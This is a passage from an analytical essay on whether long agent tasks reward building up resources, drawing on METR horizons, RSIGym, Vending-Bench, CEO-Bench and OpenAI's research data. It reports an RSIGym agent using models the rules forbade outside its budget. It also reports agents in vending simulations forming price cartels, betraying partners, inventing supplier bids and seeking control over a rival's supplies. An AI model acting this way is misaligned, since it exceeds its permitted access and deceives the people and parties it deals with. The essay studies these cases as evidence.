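Scholl also thinks that benchmarks favour problems whose solutions are easy to specify in advance, and that developers can train models on those problems. Models may therefore do unusually well on the tasks that fit METR's method, and those tasks may require an agent to discover unusually little of what it needs.

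In the comments on Scholl's essay, one reader replied that a measure of AI ability doesn't have to explain differences between people, because AI systems may have different limitations. Another defended the METR trend as an observed regularity, which can be useful without a theory behind it. Scholl accepts that a seemingly distant proxy can predict well, and gives the example of Raven's Matrices, a test of abstract visual puzzles. This is a good defence of using human time to predict success, because METR has recorded both for many tasks. To defend human time as a guide to accumulation in the same way, researchers would need to compare it with how much extra resources help, which they could measure, for example, by giving agents the same task with different budgets.

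## Experiments that vary the time or money available

If we give a worker 10 hours for a job, then 20, 30 and 40, and record what she produces each time, we can see what the extra hours are worth to her. A single completion time can't show this. For task B, where a machine costs ten units and adds one unit an hour, the results would be as follows, assuming she knows in advance how long she has:

| Hours available | Units made by hand | Units under the best plan | Machines bought |
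|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 30 | 30 | 47 | 3 |
| 40 | 40 | 118 | 10 |

Going from 10 to 20 hours adds ten units, while going from 30 to 40 adds 71. Investment typically produces this kind of curve, which rises slowly at first and then faster. The curve for task A is a single step, because the worker has nothing to hand over until the whole result is ready at hour 38. A search usually gives diminishing returns. If each attempt at a problem earned a random score between 0 and 1 and only the best score counted, the average result would be 0.5 after one attempt, 0.75 after three and 0.9 after nine.

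Tasks A and B take a person about equally long, but an experiment that varied the budget could tell them apart.

### Similar curves from different causes

Gains can start slowly and then speed up even when nobody has built up any means. Suppose fifty people do task A at slightly different speeds and finish after 34 to 42 hours. Their average output stays at zero for 34 hours and then climbs steeply, although nobody bought anything.

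Repeated attempts can also make a larger budget more useful. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) describes a method where several agents try the same computer task and a judge picks the best attempt. On small budgets a single agent did best, because sharing the steps left each agent with too few to finish. Four agents sharing 200 steps beat a single agent with 100 by about 4 percentage points, and the largest gain, about 6 points, came from ten agents sharing 1,000 steps. These gains didn't require the agents to build anything that made later work easier.

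The results also depend on whether experimenters use one long run or a separate run for each budget. A worker who expects to have 40 hours for task B, and therefore buys ten machines, has delivered nothing after 20 hours and only eight units after 30. Reading the whole curve off this one run would badly underestimate what she could do with a shorter deadline. Separate runs with announced budgets avoid this problem if the worker takes the budget into account. AI agents can do this to some extent. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), agents that could see how many tool calls they had left chose different strategies on large and small budgets. Without that information, an agent searching the web used up its calls on brute-force searches and failed to answer the question.

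### Where people overtake agents

RE-Bench (2024) provided early curves of this kind for both people and agents. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, its designers intended most human experts to make progress on a problem within eight hours. RE-Bench compared scores by time and by money, but the money figures excluded the cost of running experiments.

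It is one of the tests in which agents did well on small budgets but fell behind people on large ones. METR (2026) cites another example, PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark in which agents reproduce machine-learning papers. Both results come from models that are now old. Most newer benchmarks of AI research don't show how people's scores change with more time, because they record either no human score or only one, after 8 or 40 hours.

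People may have gained more from extra time because they built something useful in the first few hours, such as a quick way to test ideas. METR's apple-picking model explains the difference without any such investment. The agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, like a short person who can reach only the low apples on a tree. It finds those quickly and then makes little progress, while people, like taller pickers, continue at a steady pace. The model also explains why running the agent again doesn't double the gain, since the low apples are already gone. Building something useful first would be like fetching a ladder, because it would let the agent find improvements that were previously out of reach.

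### The expenditure horizon

METR turned the point where the curves cross into a measure. An agent's expenditure horizon on a problem is the budget at which the agent and a person achieve the same improvement. With less money than that, the agent is the better buy, and with more, the person is. If A(x) is the percentage improvement an agent achieves for x dollars, and each 1% costs c dollars of human work, the horizon E is the budget at which

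A(E) = E/c

Suppose an agent gains 1% for its first $500 and nothing after that, while a person needs $2,500 for each 1%. The horizon is $2,500, and it would still be $2,500 if the agent needed only $250 for its 1%. So once an agent has stopped improving, making its work cheaper doesn't change the horizon, but helping it find further improvements does.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. From May 2024 to April 2026, contributors cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes over 82 records.

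To estimate the human cost, METR interviewed two prolific contributors. They recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had an AI model estimate the effort behind every record, using the code and the discussion around it. The estimates for those six records were too low, so METR raised all the model's estimates by 58%. This gave about 16 hours for each 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500 at a wage of $150 an hour.

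Six AI models then worked alone on the record from March 2026, which took 85.56 seconds. METR spent up to $10,000 on each five-day run, including 32 graphics processors. Training times vary by chance, so METR re-ran the agents' solutions many times and found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had achieved nothing. The other four models had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest and made training about 1.5% faster, while GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. As The Decoder pointed out, METR didn't test the newer Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

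Because the human cost is so uncertain, METR repeated the calculation with two other values. Each horizon also gives us a point on the agent's own curve, since the improvement at the crossing is the horizon divided by the human cost:

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Improvement there | GPT-5.5: horizon | Improvement there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
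| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

The curves flatten sharply. For Opus 4.8, the $11,100 between the last two points adds 0.12 percentage points, while a person would add more than 4 points for the same money, by METR's main estimate. The $14,400 figure is also above METR's stated limit of $10,000 for a run, so it may be extrapolated from the flat part of the curve. The curves show no sign that early spending made later spending more productive, although three points are too few to rule out a short stretch where it did.

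The measure also depends heavily on the human cost. In the table, raising that cost tenfold raises the horizon of Opus 4.8 by a factor of 120. The improvement at the crossing is more stable than the horizon, as METR expects, but it still changes elevenfold between the first two rows.

METR gives several other reasons for caution:

- The starting record already contained improvements made by agents, which left fewer of the kind that agents find easily.
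- Developers may have trained their models on the speedrun.
- The agents ran experiments wastefully, and these made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.
- The contest's maintainer would accept only about 60% of the speed-up from Opus 4.8 and 50% of that from GPT-5.5. He rejected some changes as brittle tricks that depended on the exact target.

The agents' behaviour looks much more like searching than investing in building up means for later work. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, most of them different combinations of a few settings, and the maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

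The measure would also be confusing for an agent that invested well. Suppose an agent spends its first $2,000 building tools and improves nothing, then gains 2% for every further $1,000. Its curve crosses a person's at $2,500, when both have gained 1%, but now the person is the better buy below that budget and the agent is the better buy above it. METR's definition assumes that agents' returns diminish faster than people's, and METR expects this to stop being true eventually.

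### Investment hidden in a straight line

Human contributors to the speedrun needed roughly 16 hours for each 1% of progress, and this rate held steady as the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. The interviews suggest that contributors built up something useful along the way, although the steady rate alone might suggest they did not.

One contributor spent about 70 hours on his first record, mostly learning the code and how to submit his work. The other built a platform for running experiments quickly. Neither found that improvements took less time as he gained experience. They told METR that their tools and intuition got better while the remaining ideas became harder to find, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Without that early work, each 1% improvement might have taken them longer than the last.

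The curve also leaves out the work that other people put into developing the techniques contributors used. In the contest's early phase, a 1% improvement cost only about $200, because contributors could use techniques from published research. In a separate history of the speedrun, METR (2026) found that only one of the first 20 records rested on an idea invented for the contest, compared with a third of the later ones. Earlier researchers had done much of the work, but the budget doesn't include their hours.

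More money probably wouldn't have helped the contributors much. Each spent around $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all his records combined, and one told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". The speedrun took people an estimated 1,650 hours in total, far longer than any task in METR's original suite, but its length alone gave them little reason to raise funds.

### Better tools and bigger budgets

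An experiment can also vary the tools people use and measure how much time those tools save. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned each participant Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 as an assistant. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a saving of 45%.

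This comes close to timing the same job with and without a purchase. But METR gave participants their assistants, so the time saved doesn't account for the cost of getting the better one. The study was also a pilot on a single task. Repeating it with tasks of different lengths would show whether a better assistant saves a larger share of the time on longer ones.

In *RSIGym*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) let agents decide how to divide a budget. Six models, including Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, each tried to improve a smaller AI system on five benchmarks, with $500 to spend per benchmark. They could spend it on training, trial runs, and help from a stronger model in producing training examples, and could check their balance at any time. The smaller system improved in 29 of the 30 cases.

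Higher spending didn't reliably bring better results. Opus 5 came first after spending $1,910 of its $2,500, while Opus 5.5 spent $2,084 and came second. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash spent $1,096 and came third. GPT-6 Sol came last, but it spent only $162, and on two benchmarks it submitted a system without completing a single trial evaluation.

Meng and colleagues then doubled the budget to $1,000 for Opus 5 and Astra on two of the benchmarks. Three of the four results improved, two of them by less than 3 percentage points. In the fourth case, Opus 5 spent $869 instead of $440 and scored 6 points lower. With only one run for each combination, chance could account for much of these differences. No agent used its whole budget, so these runs don't show how an agent would perform if money were scarce.

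Training examples are a resource that an agent pays for early and uses later, and their returns varied widely. DeepSeek trained its system on 227 examples of software work, which raised the success rate on a trial set from 34% to 60%. In a run without internet access, Opus 5 expanded its training set from 45 to 1,691 examples with no improvement. It eventually traced the problem to the format of the examples, which had taught the system to skip its reasoning. After Opus 5 had spent $469, the final system still did slightly worse than the one it started with. Checking the first small batch carefully could have saved most of that money.

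RSIGym also removes one common reason for agents to spend time on preparation. In PostTrainBench, an older benchmark, agents receive a graphics processor and have to build their own training system before they can start. Meng and colleagues provide that system ready-made so that agents can spend more of their time on research. Testing agents on the same problem with and without the ready-made system could show how much this preparation helps and how well agents do it.

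### What a larger budget would be worth

In all these experiments, the researchers set the budget. The slope of the curve shows what an agent would gain from a little more money, but the agent has no legitimate way to get more. We have to infer whether trying to get it would be worthwhile, and we don't know how much time or money the attempt would take.

An agent that gains little from spending more on its own work could still gain a lot from hiring people. For Opus 4.8 on the speedrun, the flat curve implies that another $1,000 for more of the same work would be almost worthless. But if it spent $3,300 on its own work and the remaining $6,700 of a $10,000 budget on human contributors, the total improvement would be about 4%, compared with about 1.5% from working alone. Switching to people earlier would be better still, because METR calculates that the best time to switch is when the next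 dollar buys as much improvement from a person as from the agent. These estimates assume that suitable people are available at $150 an hour and that the agent hasn't used up the ideas they would have found.

Money may be an even smaller constraint on the tasks behind METR's time horizons. Redwood Research estimates that current models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as horizons have grown. By that estimate, an agent could spend about thirty times as much and still cost no more than a person. If it fails anyway, it probably lacks skill, information or access rather than money.

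A direct test would set all agents the same task but let only some of them give up part of their budget early for a chance to increase the rest. The difference in results would measure the benefit of that option, and the agents' choices would show whether they recognised it.

In one RSIGym run, an agent using Opus 5 found a way to use AI models, including some the rules didn't allow, without the cost counting against its budget. Meng and colleagues stopped the run after about six cents' worth of this use and excluded it from their results. The agent hadn't submitted anything, so we can't tell whether the extra access would have helped. But it had only just started spending its $500 budget, which suggests an agent may look for outside resources long before its budget runs out.

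*BAGEN* (2026) comes closer to the direct test by including tasks in which agents manage cash, stock and credit. Holding more stock can raise revenue but takes up warehouse space, and borrowing provides cash now that must be repaid later. An agent can therefore increase its funds during the task. *BAGEN* mainly tests whether agents can predict how much of their budget they will need, and it found that their estimates were systematically too optimistic. An agent that underestimates what it will need will probably also see too little reason to borrow or earn more, even when doing so would help.

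## Simulated businesses and factories, where building up means is the task

Some benchmarks start an agent with a little money or an empty plot of land and score it on how much it owns or has produced when the run ends. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark of vending operations, lists recent simulations of online stores, a cross-border shop and a supermarket. It contrasts them with tests that end once a task, conversation or sale is complete, because a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterwards.

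If long tasks generally rewarded building up means, models with long task horizons should do well in these simulations. Three of the simulations, of a vending machine, a factory and a software company, differ in how much an agent can build up and how long it waits for the benefit.

### One vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an AI agent $500 and a simulated vending machine with twelve slots. The agent finds wholesalers, orders stock by email and tells a helper program to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. A language model writes the suppliers' replies. Sales depend on price, variety, the weather and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and a run ends early if the agent can't pay this fee ten days in a row. Otherwise it lasts 2,000 messages, usually about 25 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). The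 score is the agent's net worth, including unsold stock at its wholesale price.

Each decision is simple, but early models couldn't keep making sensible ones. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but every model had runs that went badly wrong. Typically, an agent assumed an order had arrived because the delivery date had come, failed to restock the machine, and reacted wildly instead of checking again later. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. Full memory doesn't seem to explain these failures, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its memory filled up.

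These agents failed mainly at keeping track of a business. The machine also limits how much an owner can usefully invest. Suppose she buys drinks for $1.50, sells them for $2.15 and spends all the money from sales on new stock. She more than doubles her money in two rounds. But one machine holds only so much and serves only so many customers, so buying more stock soon stops increasing sales. After that, her money grows by about the same amount each day.

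Backlund and Petersson tested a small model, GPT-4o mini, with different starting balances. It sold far fewer items with $100 than with $500, but only slightly more with $2,500 than with $500. The results varied too much between runs for a firm conclusion, but they fit a business that needs some starting capital and gains little from having more.

The successor, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a full simulated year. The Japanese news site TechFeed reports that a run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and 60 to 100 million tokens. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Unsold stock adds nothing to the score, so a good plan would let it run down in the last weeks.

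In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 topped the leaderboard with an average of $11,182. Andon Labs, the San Francisco start-up that makes the benchmark, estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000. The person in the original test did far worse than that, gaining about $5 per simulated day, compared with about $29 for Opus 5 and about $171 for the estimated strategy. The original and current versions have different rules, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that skill in running the machine matters far more than the time spent running it.

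A year-end average doesn't show when an agent invested or whether it stopped in time. *AutoVend* argues more broadly that final outcomes alone show little about why agents succeed or fail.

### A factory with the machines supplied, or not

Factorio is a computer game in which players mine ore, build machines that make parts for other machines, and spend resources on research that unlocks better machines. *Factorio Learning Environment* (Hopkins, Bakler and Khan, 2025) lets language models play it by writing short Python programs, under two sets of rules.

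In "lab play", an agent has to build a production line that makes a given item at a given rate, such as 16 plastic bars a minute. It starts with all the parts it needs and all research complete, and has 128 calls to the game to finish. In "open play", the agent is told to build the largest factory possible within 5,000 steps. It starts on an unbounded map full of raw materials and has to make its machines and supply the materials for its research. Its score depends on the value of everything it produces.

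The same game can offer a large accumulation opportunity or almost none, depending on what the agent starts with. Lab play resembles METR's task suite, where the starter files supply most of what an agent needs.

Even in open play, getting the best equipment isn't always wise. Each level of research takes roughly twice the resources of the one before, so the tenth level takes about 500 times as much as the first. Hopkins and colleagues also point out that stone furnaces, which take less to build, give a better return than steel ones until the player has faster conveyor belts. An agent that upgraded at every chance would waste much of what it produced.

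The better models did invest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet built a laboratory, set aside production for research and unlocked electric arms that move items between machines. Its median score was 293,206, more than five times the 54,998 of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta that never built more than very short production lines. Yet the two models made or unlocked almost the same number of new kinds of item and technology, 28 and 26. The difference in score therefore seems to come mostly from how much each model made.

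Weaker models often started well and fell behind once they needed automation and transport. Hopkins and colleagues plotted score against steps on logarithmic axes, and the models that invested heavily in research had different slopes from the rest. A slope of 1 means that doubling the steps doubles the score, and a slope of 2 means that doubling the steps quadruples it. A test that stopped after a few hundred steps would have missed much of the difference between models.

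Accumulated means can also make further work harder. Agents that tried to extend a factory often broke the part that already worked, and even the best models struggled to coordinate more than six machines when making complicated items. In lab play, where agents did not need to invest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed only 7 of the 24 tasks. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are better evidence about the environment than about what current models can do.

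### A software company with 500 days

Returns on investment come later in *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), which simulates running a software company. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, buys advertising, funds product development and negotiates with business customers. Its score is the cash it holds after 500 simulated days, and the run ends at once if its cash falls below zero.

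An agent can build up paying customers, product quality, reputation, server capacity and knowledge of the market. Some of the 26 customer groups stay hidden until the agent pays for research to find them. Most of these investments cost money immediately and pay back weeks later, if at all.

Competitors reduce the return on improving a product. When they respond to an agent's product, customers' expectations rise by 20% to 50% of its total improvement so far. If the agent has raised quality by 10 points, a response cancels 2 to 5 of them. Improvements aimed at particular customer groups are harder to copy, and the better models relied on them more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on them and Claude Opus 4.8 spent 51%, compared with 11% for xAI's Grok 4.20.

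Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each and compared their best runs. Only three models finished with more than they started with, and a simple program that used no AI model beat them all:

| | Final cash, best run | Bankruptcies | Customers in the best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | $15.8 million | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 | A smaller base, kept into the final week |
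| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 | Fastest early growth, none left by day 420 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 | A large early base, none left by mid-run |

Nine other models ended their best runs with between $33,000 and $365,000, and the remaining four went bankrupt in every run. An agent that spent almost nothing would presumably have kept most of its $1 million. For 13 of the 16 models, then, trying to build a business was probably worse than leaving the money alone, even though Chen and colleagues very roughly estimate that an agent could earn up to $2.2 billion.

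The winning program keeps its prices fixed, concentrates on a few customer groups and adjusts server capacity to recent use. Chen and colleagues chose its settings by trying many combinations in the simulator, whereas an agent has to discover what works while its money runs down. The program's success suggests that a good plan can be simple to carry out, and that much of the difficulty lies in learning which investments pay off.

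### Investing early and stopping in time

The best plan in such a business is to invest early and stop once too little time remains for a purchase to pay for itself. Suppose winning a customer costs $60 in advertising and each customer brings in $20 of profit a month. The advertising then takes about 90 days to pay for itself, so the company should stop buying it around day 410, when about 90 days remain.

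All three profitable models grew early and wound down later, but in different ways. GPT-5.6 Sol won customers fastest, then let their number fall gradually to zero. Opus 4.8 tried many approaches at first and became passive once it had a comfortable amount of cash. Fable 5 kept adjusting its plans until late in the run. On day 469 it wrote a program to forecast its cash for the remaining weeks. The forecast was based on cutting weekly operating spending from $35,000 to $7,000 by the end, the kind of deliberate wind-down an optimal plan would include.

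It is harder to say whether the other two stopped too soon. Having no customers for the last 80 days may have forgone little money, since Fable 5 already had $12.59 million on day 469 and added only about $43,000 after that. Each pattern also comes from a single run. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs ended in bankruptcy around day 190, long before it could wind anything down.

When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days, none of the models they tested finished above its starting balance. They conclude that most models coordinate decisions poorly even towards a short-term goal. The models may also have spent money that couldn't earn a return by the deadline. With the customers in the example above, the best advertising budget for 50 days would be zero. Ending slightly below $1 million might then be close to the best possible result, so the size of the losses matters more than the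 fact that every model lost money.

### Comparing the scores with task horizons

Newer and generally stronger models tend to do better in these simulations, as they do on METR's tasks. The two sets of results seem to agree much less closely when individual models are compared. In CEO-Bench, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 held $6.58 million at one point, but its best completed run ended with $33,000. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model, finished with $60,000.

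METR's time horizons for the strongest models are too uncertain to rank the models reliably. The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol alone run from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR counts cheating. But even without exact horizons, we can tell that ranking Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 by horizon would give the wrong order for one of two business simulations. In CEO-Bench, Opus 4.8 finished its best run with $2.4 million and the older Opus 4.7 with $71,000. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the opposite order on Vending-Bench 2, where Opus 4.8 did much worse than previous Opus and Sonnet models.

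Chance could explain part of this reversal. CEO-Bench has only three runs per model, and Opus 4.7 survived longer on average, 414 days compared with 378. Disposition could also explain part of it, since Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 largely avoided the deceptive tactics of earlier Claude models, which may have cost it money.

The same model can also be much better or worse at building up a business depending on the software around it. Chen and colleagues used a minimal program to connect each model to the simulation. When they replaced it with popular programming tools, Claude Code for Fable 5 and Codex for GPT-5.6 Sol, the agents took far fewer actions per simulated day and earned less. The researchers suspect that these tools' instructions focus too much on software engineering.

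### Nothing to time

It is unclear what human completion time to assign to any of these simulations. *The Horizon Gap* defines a task as a desired end state with a criterion for checking that someone has reached it, and "make as much money as possible in a year" has no such criterion. The simulated year ends whatever the agent does, so someone who clicked through to the last day would finish in minutes with a terrible score.

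The person who tried Vending-Bench worked for five hours and got through 67 simulated days. At that pace, a full year would take about 27 hours, but this figure reflects how much attention the person gave each day. Someone who compared more suppliers would take longer and might earn more, while someone who ordered in bulk might finish sooner and earn less. Message counts also depend on how much is done each day. OpenAI's o3-mini reached day 222 within its 2,000-message limit, partly because it often just waited for the next day.

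Token count is no better as a substitute, because a run of Vending-Bench uses more than 20 million tokens on decisions that are simple, as Wang and colleagues point out.

One remedy would be to set a target, such as reaching $10,000, and record how many hours of work a skilled person needs to reach it. Those hours could still be far fewer than the hours that pass, because customers buy at their own pace. If running the machine for a year took 27 hours of work, it would count as a task of about two-thirds of a working week on METR's scale. But a decision in January could affect the balance in December, so an agent might need to plan months ahead in a job that takes a person only a few days of work.

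### Conduct in pursuit of profit

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents in the same place, each with its own vending machine, and lets them email each other, trade and send money. In a round on 24 July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 with about $3,200. The agents knew that their rivals were AI models but not which ones.

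According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and its two competitors were all buying drinks for $1.50 when it proposed a cartel in which nobody would sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14, which made it the cheapest seller and reduced its 65-cent margin by one cent.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented bids from rival suppliers, broke agreements with other agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. It links this conduct to the $11,182 record, but TechFeed makes clear that the record comes from the single-agent version. TechFeed also reports that Anthropic had announced days earlier that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among recent models. A low rate in a developer's own tests evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will act honestly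 when competing for money.

How often this happens is known for only a few cases. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations. It was also the only model to propose price collusion when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the Arena. In one case it planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. This plan is closer to what people fear from acquisitive agents than a large bank balance is, because Fable 5 sought lasting control over someone else's business.

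The design of the simulation partly determines whether such tactics work. Chen and colleagues criticise Vending-Bench because its suppliers are language models, which may reward promises that no real supplier would believe. In CEO-Bench, fixed rules decide almost every outcome. Customers compare the product's quality with its price, so an agent can't talk them into paying more. A model that often lies in Vending-Bench might have much less reason to lie in CEO-Bench.

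None of this shows that the models have a general drive to gather money. TechRepublic describes the assignment in the Arena as making more money than the other models, so an agent that accumulates cash is following its instructions. The methods a model chooses are better evidence of its disposition. Earlier Claude models and Opus 4.8 all had the goal of maximising their balance, but Andon Labs found deception and power-seeking only in the earlier models. Opus 4.8 still joined some cartels, though fewer than the earlier models did.

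Two older results from Vending-Bench hint at what agents do when they have no pressure to earn or no use for more stock. When Backlund and Petersson removed the $2 daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and often just waited for the next day, which hardly suggests a desire for wealth. In its most profitable run, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new products while it had plenty in storage. Backlund and Petersson call this mismanagement, but the score barely penalized it because unsold stock counted at full wholesale price.

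A more revealing experiment would use the same machine but change the agent's goal to keeping every slot full for a year at the lowest prices that cover its costs. The agent would need a modest reserve for late deliveries and little else. If it still built up thousands of dollars, or tried to take control of its rivals' supplies, the instruction to make a profit could no longer explain that behavior.

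## What agents did in real work and in reported incidents

In the simulated businesses, agents accumulated money because researchers had told them to. Agents doing real work mostly have other assignments, such as fixing a program or checking an experiment. If long tasks generally made accumulating resources worthwhile, agents on longer assignments should more often ask for extra computing power, access or helpers, or take them without asking. Companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at their employees' tasks, and developers have described a few incidents in which agents took access or computing power that nobody had asked them to acquire.

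### Agents on OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gave success rates for coding agents on tasks from the company's own researchers. For tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

The rates also varied widely with the kind of work. The second and fourth rows of this table come from a Russian news account, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

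| Kind of work | Success rate without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

OpenAI described its method in September, in an earlier edition of *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI agent classified researchers' sessions as successes or failures, and OpenAI excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. OpenAI used an estimate of the time a person would need as a proxy for difficulty. In the September data, people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The November figures are for agents working on their own and use an updated method, so the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable.

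Leaving out uncertain outcomes could change the rates considerably, just as the treatment of cheating changed METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Success is also harder to judge in real work than in a benchmark. Lee points out that people may disagree about whether a finished task was done well. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to fix.

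In October, the success rate was 11 percentage points lower on tasks of four to eight hours than on tasks of two to four hours. The rate for writing code to run finished models was 54 points below the rate for monitoring training runs. Some of that gap could come from length, if monitoring tasks tend to be short. But if every doubling of length reduced the odds of success by as much as it did in October, the coding tasks would have to take a person about 40 times as long as the monitoring tasks to explain the whole gap. By the same calculation, launching a training run would have to take about 19 times as long as monitoring one, which seems unlikely. The kind of work therefore probably matters as well as the length.

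This also makes the rise since March harder to interpret. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents. If an organisation delegated only monitoring, at 79%, and the hardest coding, at 25%, then raising monitoring's share of the delegated tasks from 20% to 40% would lift the overall rate from 36% to 47% even if the agents had not improved.

None of these categories records whether more resources or access would have helped. An agent might fail to launch a training run because it chose a wrong setting or lacked permission to use enough processors. More access would help only in the second case, but each would count as one failure. Even a table of success rates for every combination of task length and kind of work wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

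Agents also seem to have made few of the decisions in which accumulating resources would come up. OpenAI classifies research work using a scheme from Epoch AI. The scheme's first phase, high-level planning, covers deciding what to work on and where to put resources, and it made up only a minimal share of the agents' output between January and August. People mostly decided how much computing power a project would get, and they gave the agents plenty. By October, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents' work a day at list prices.

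Agents start subagents in this work, with permission. OpenAI counts how many agents each researcher has running at once, and by mid-October more than two-thirds of researchers had run at least four at the same time. The count combines subagents with the agents that researchers launched themselves, so it can't be used to tell whether agents started more subagents on longer tasks.

OpenAI tried to measure how much its researchers value extra resources by asking what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), 27 of 28 researchers also preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer with a model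 from 2024. These choices were hypothetical, but similar questions about particular tasks, long and short, would come much closer to measuring accumulation opportunities than success rates do.

### Are workplace horizons much shorter?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the same data to argue that METR's chart greatly overstates what agents can do at work. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools.

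Naam estimates what benchmarks would predict using a rule of thumb that converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, into task horizons. Five extra points on the index correspond to about one doubling of the 80% horizon. The predicted horizons are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times too long, respectively. Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier than benchmark tasks.

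Much of the gap could arise because the two sets of times assume people with different familiarity with the work. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the code, and Naam accepts that an expert in the specific field may be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, a tenfold correction reduces the gap from 33-fold to 3.3-fold, which is less than two doublings, or about six months of progress at the recent pace. In METR's comparison, contractors took up to 18 times as long as maintainers, and a correction of that size would leave a gap of less than twofold. The correction would be smaller if OpenAI's estimates assume someone less familiar with the work.

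An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible as written. The agent then has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If its success curve is as steep as in the earlier examples, this reduces its 80% horizon to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove such failures, and he finds that the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. Still, a small error in the assumed share of impossible requests could change the horizon considerably.

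The choice between 50% and 80% matters even more for growth. Naam argues that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart would predict. As a rough check, we can fit a curve of METR's form to OpenAI's two published rates for each month, treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long:

| | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
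| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

Each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% horizons are far outside the range of the data. But the table shows how both sides could be partly right. Agents may be improving at long tasks almost as quickly as METR's chart suggests while remaining unreliable on short ones.

Agents with short horizons at work can still have a substantial effect. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR, in a study of Anthropic, estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research work, while Naam cites two economists who find that higher spending explains much of it. Under either explanation, many agents could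 speed up research by doing large numbers of short tasks, even if none of them completes a long one.

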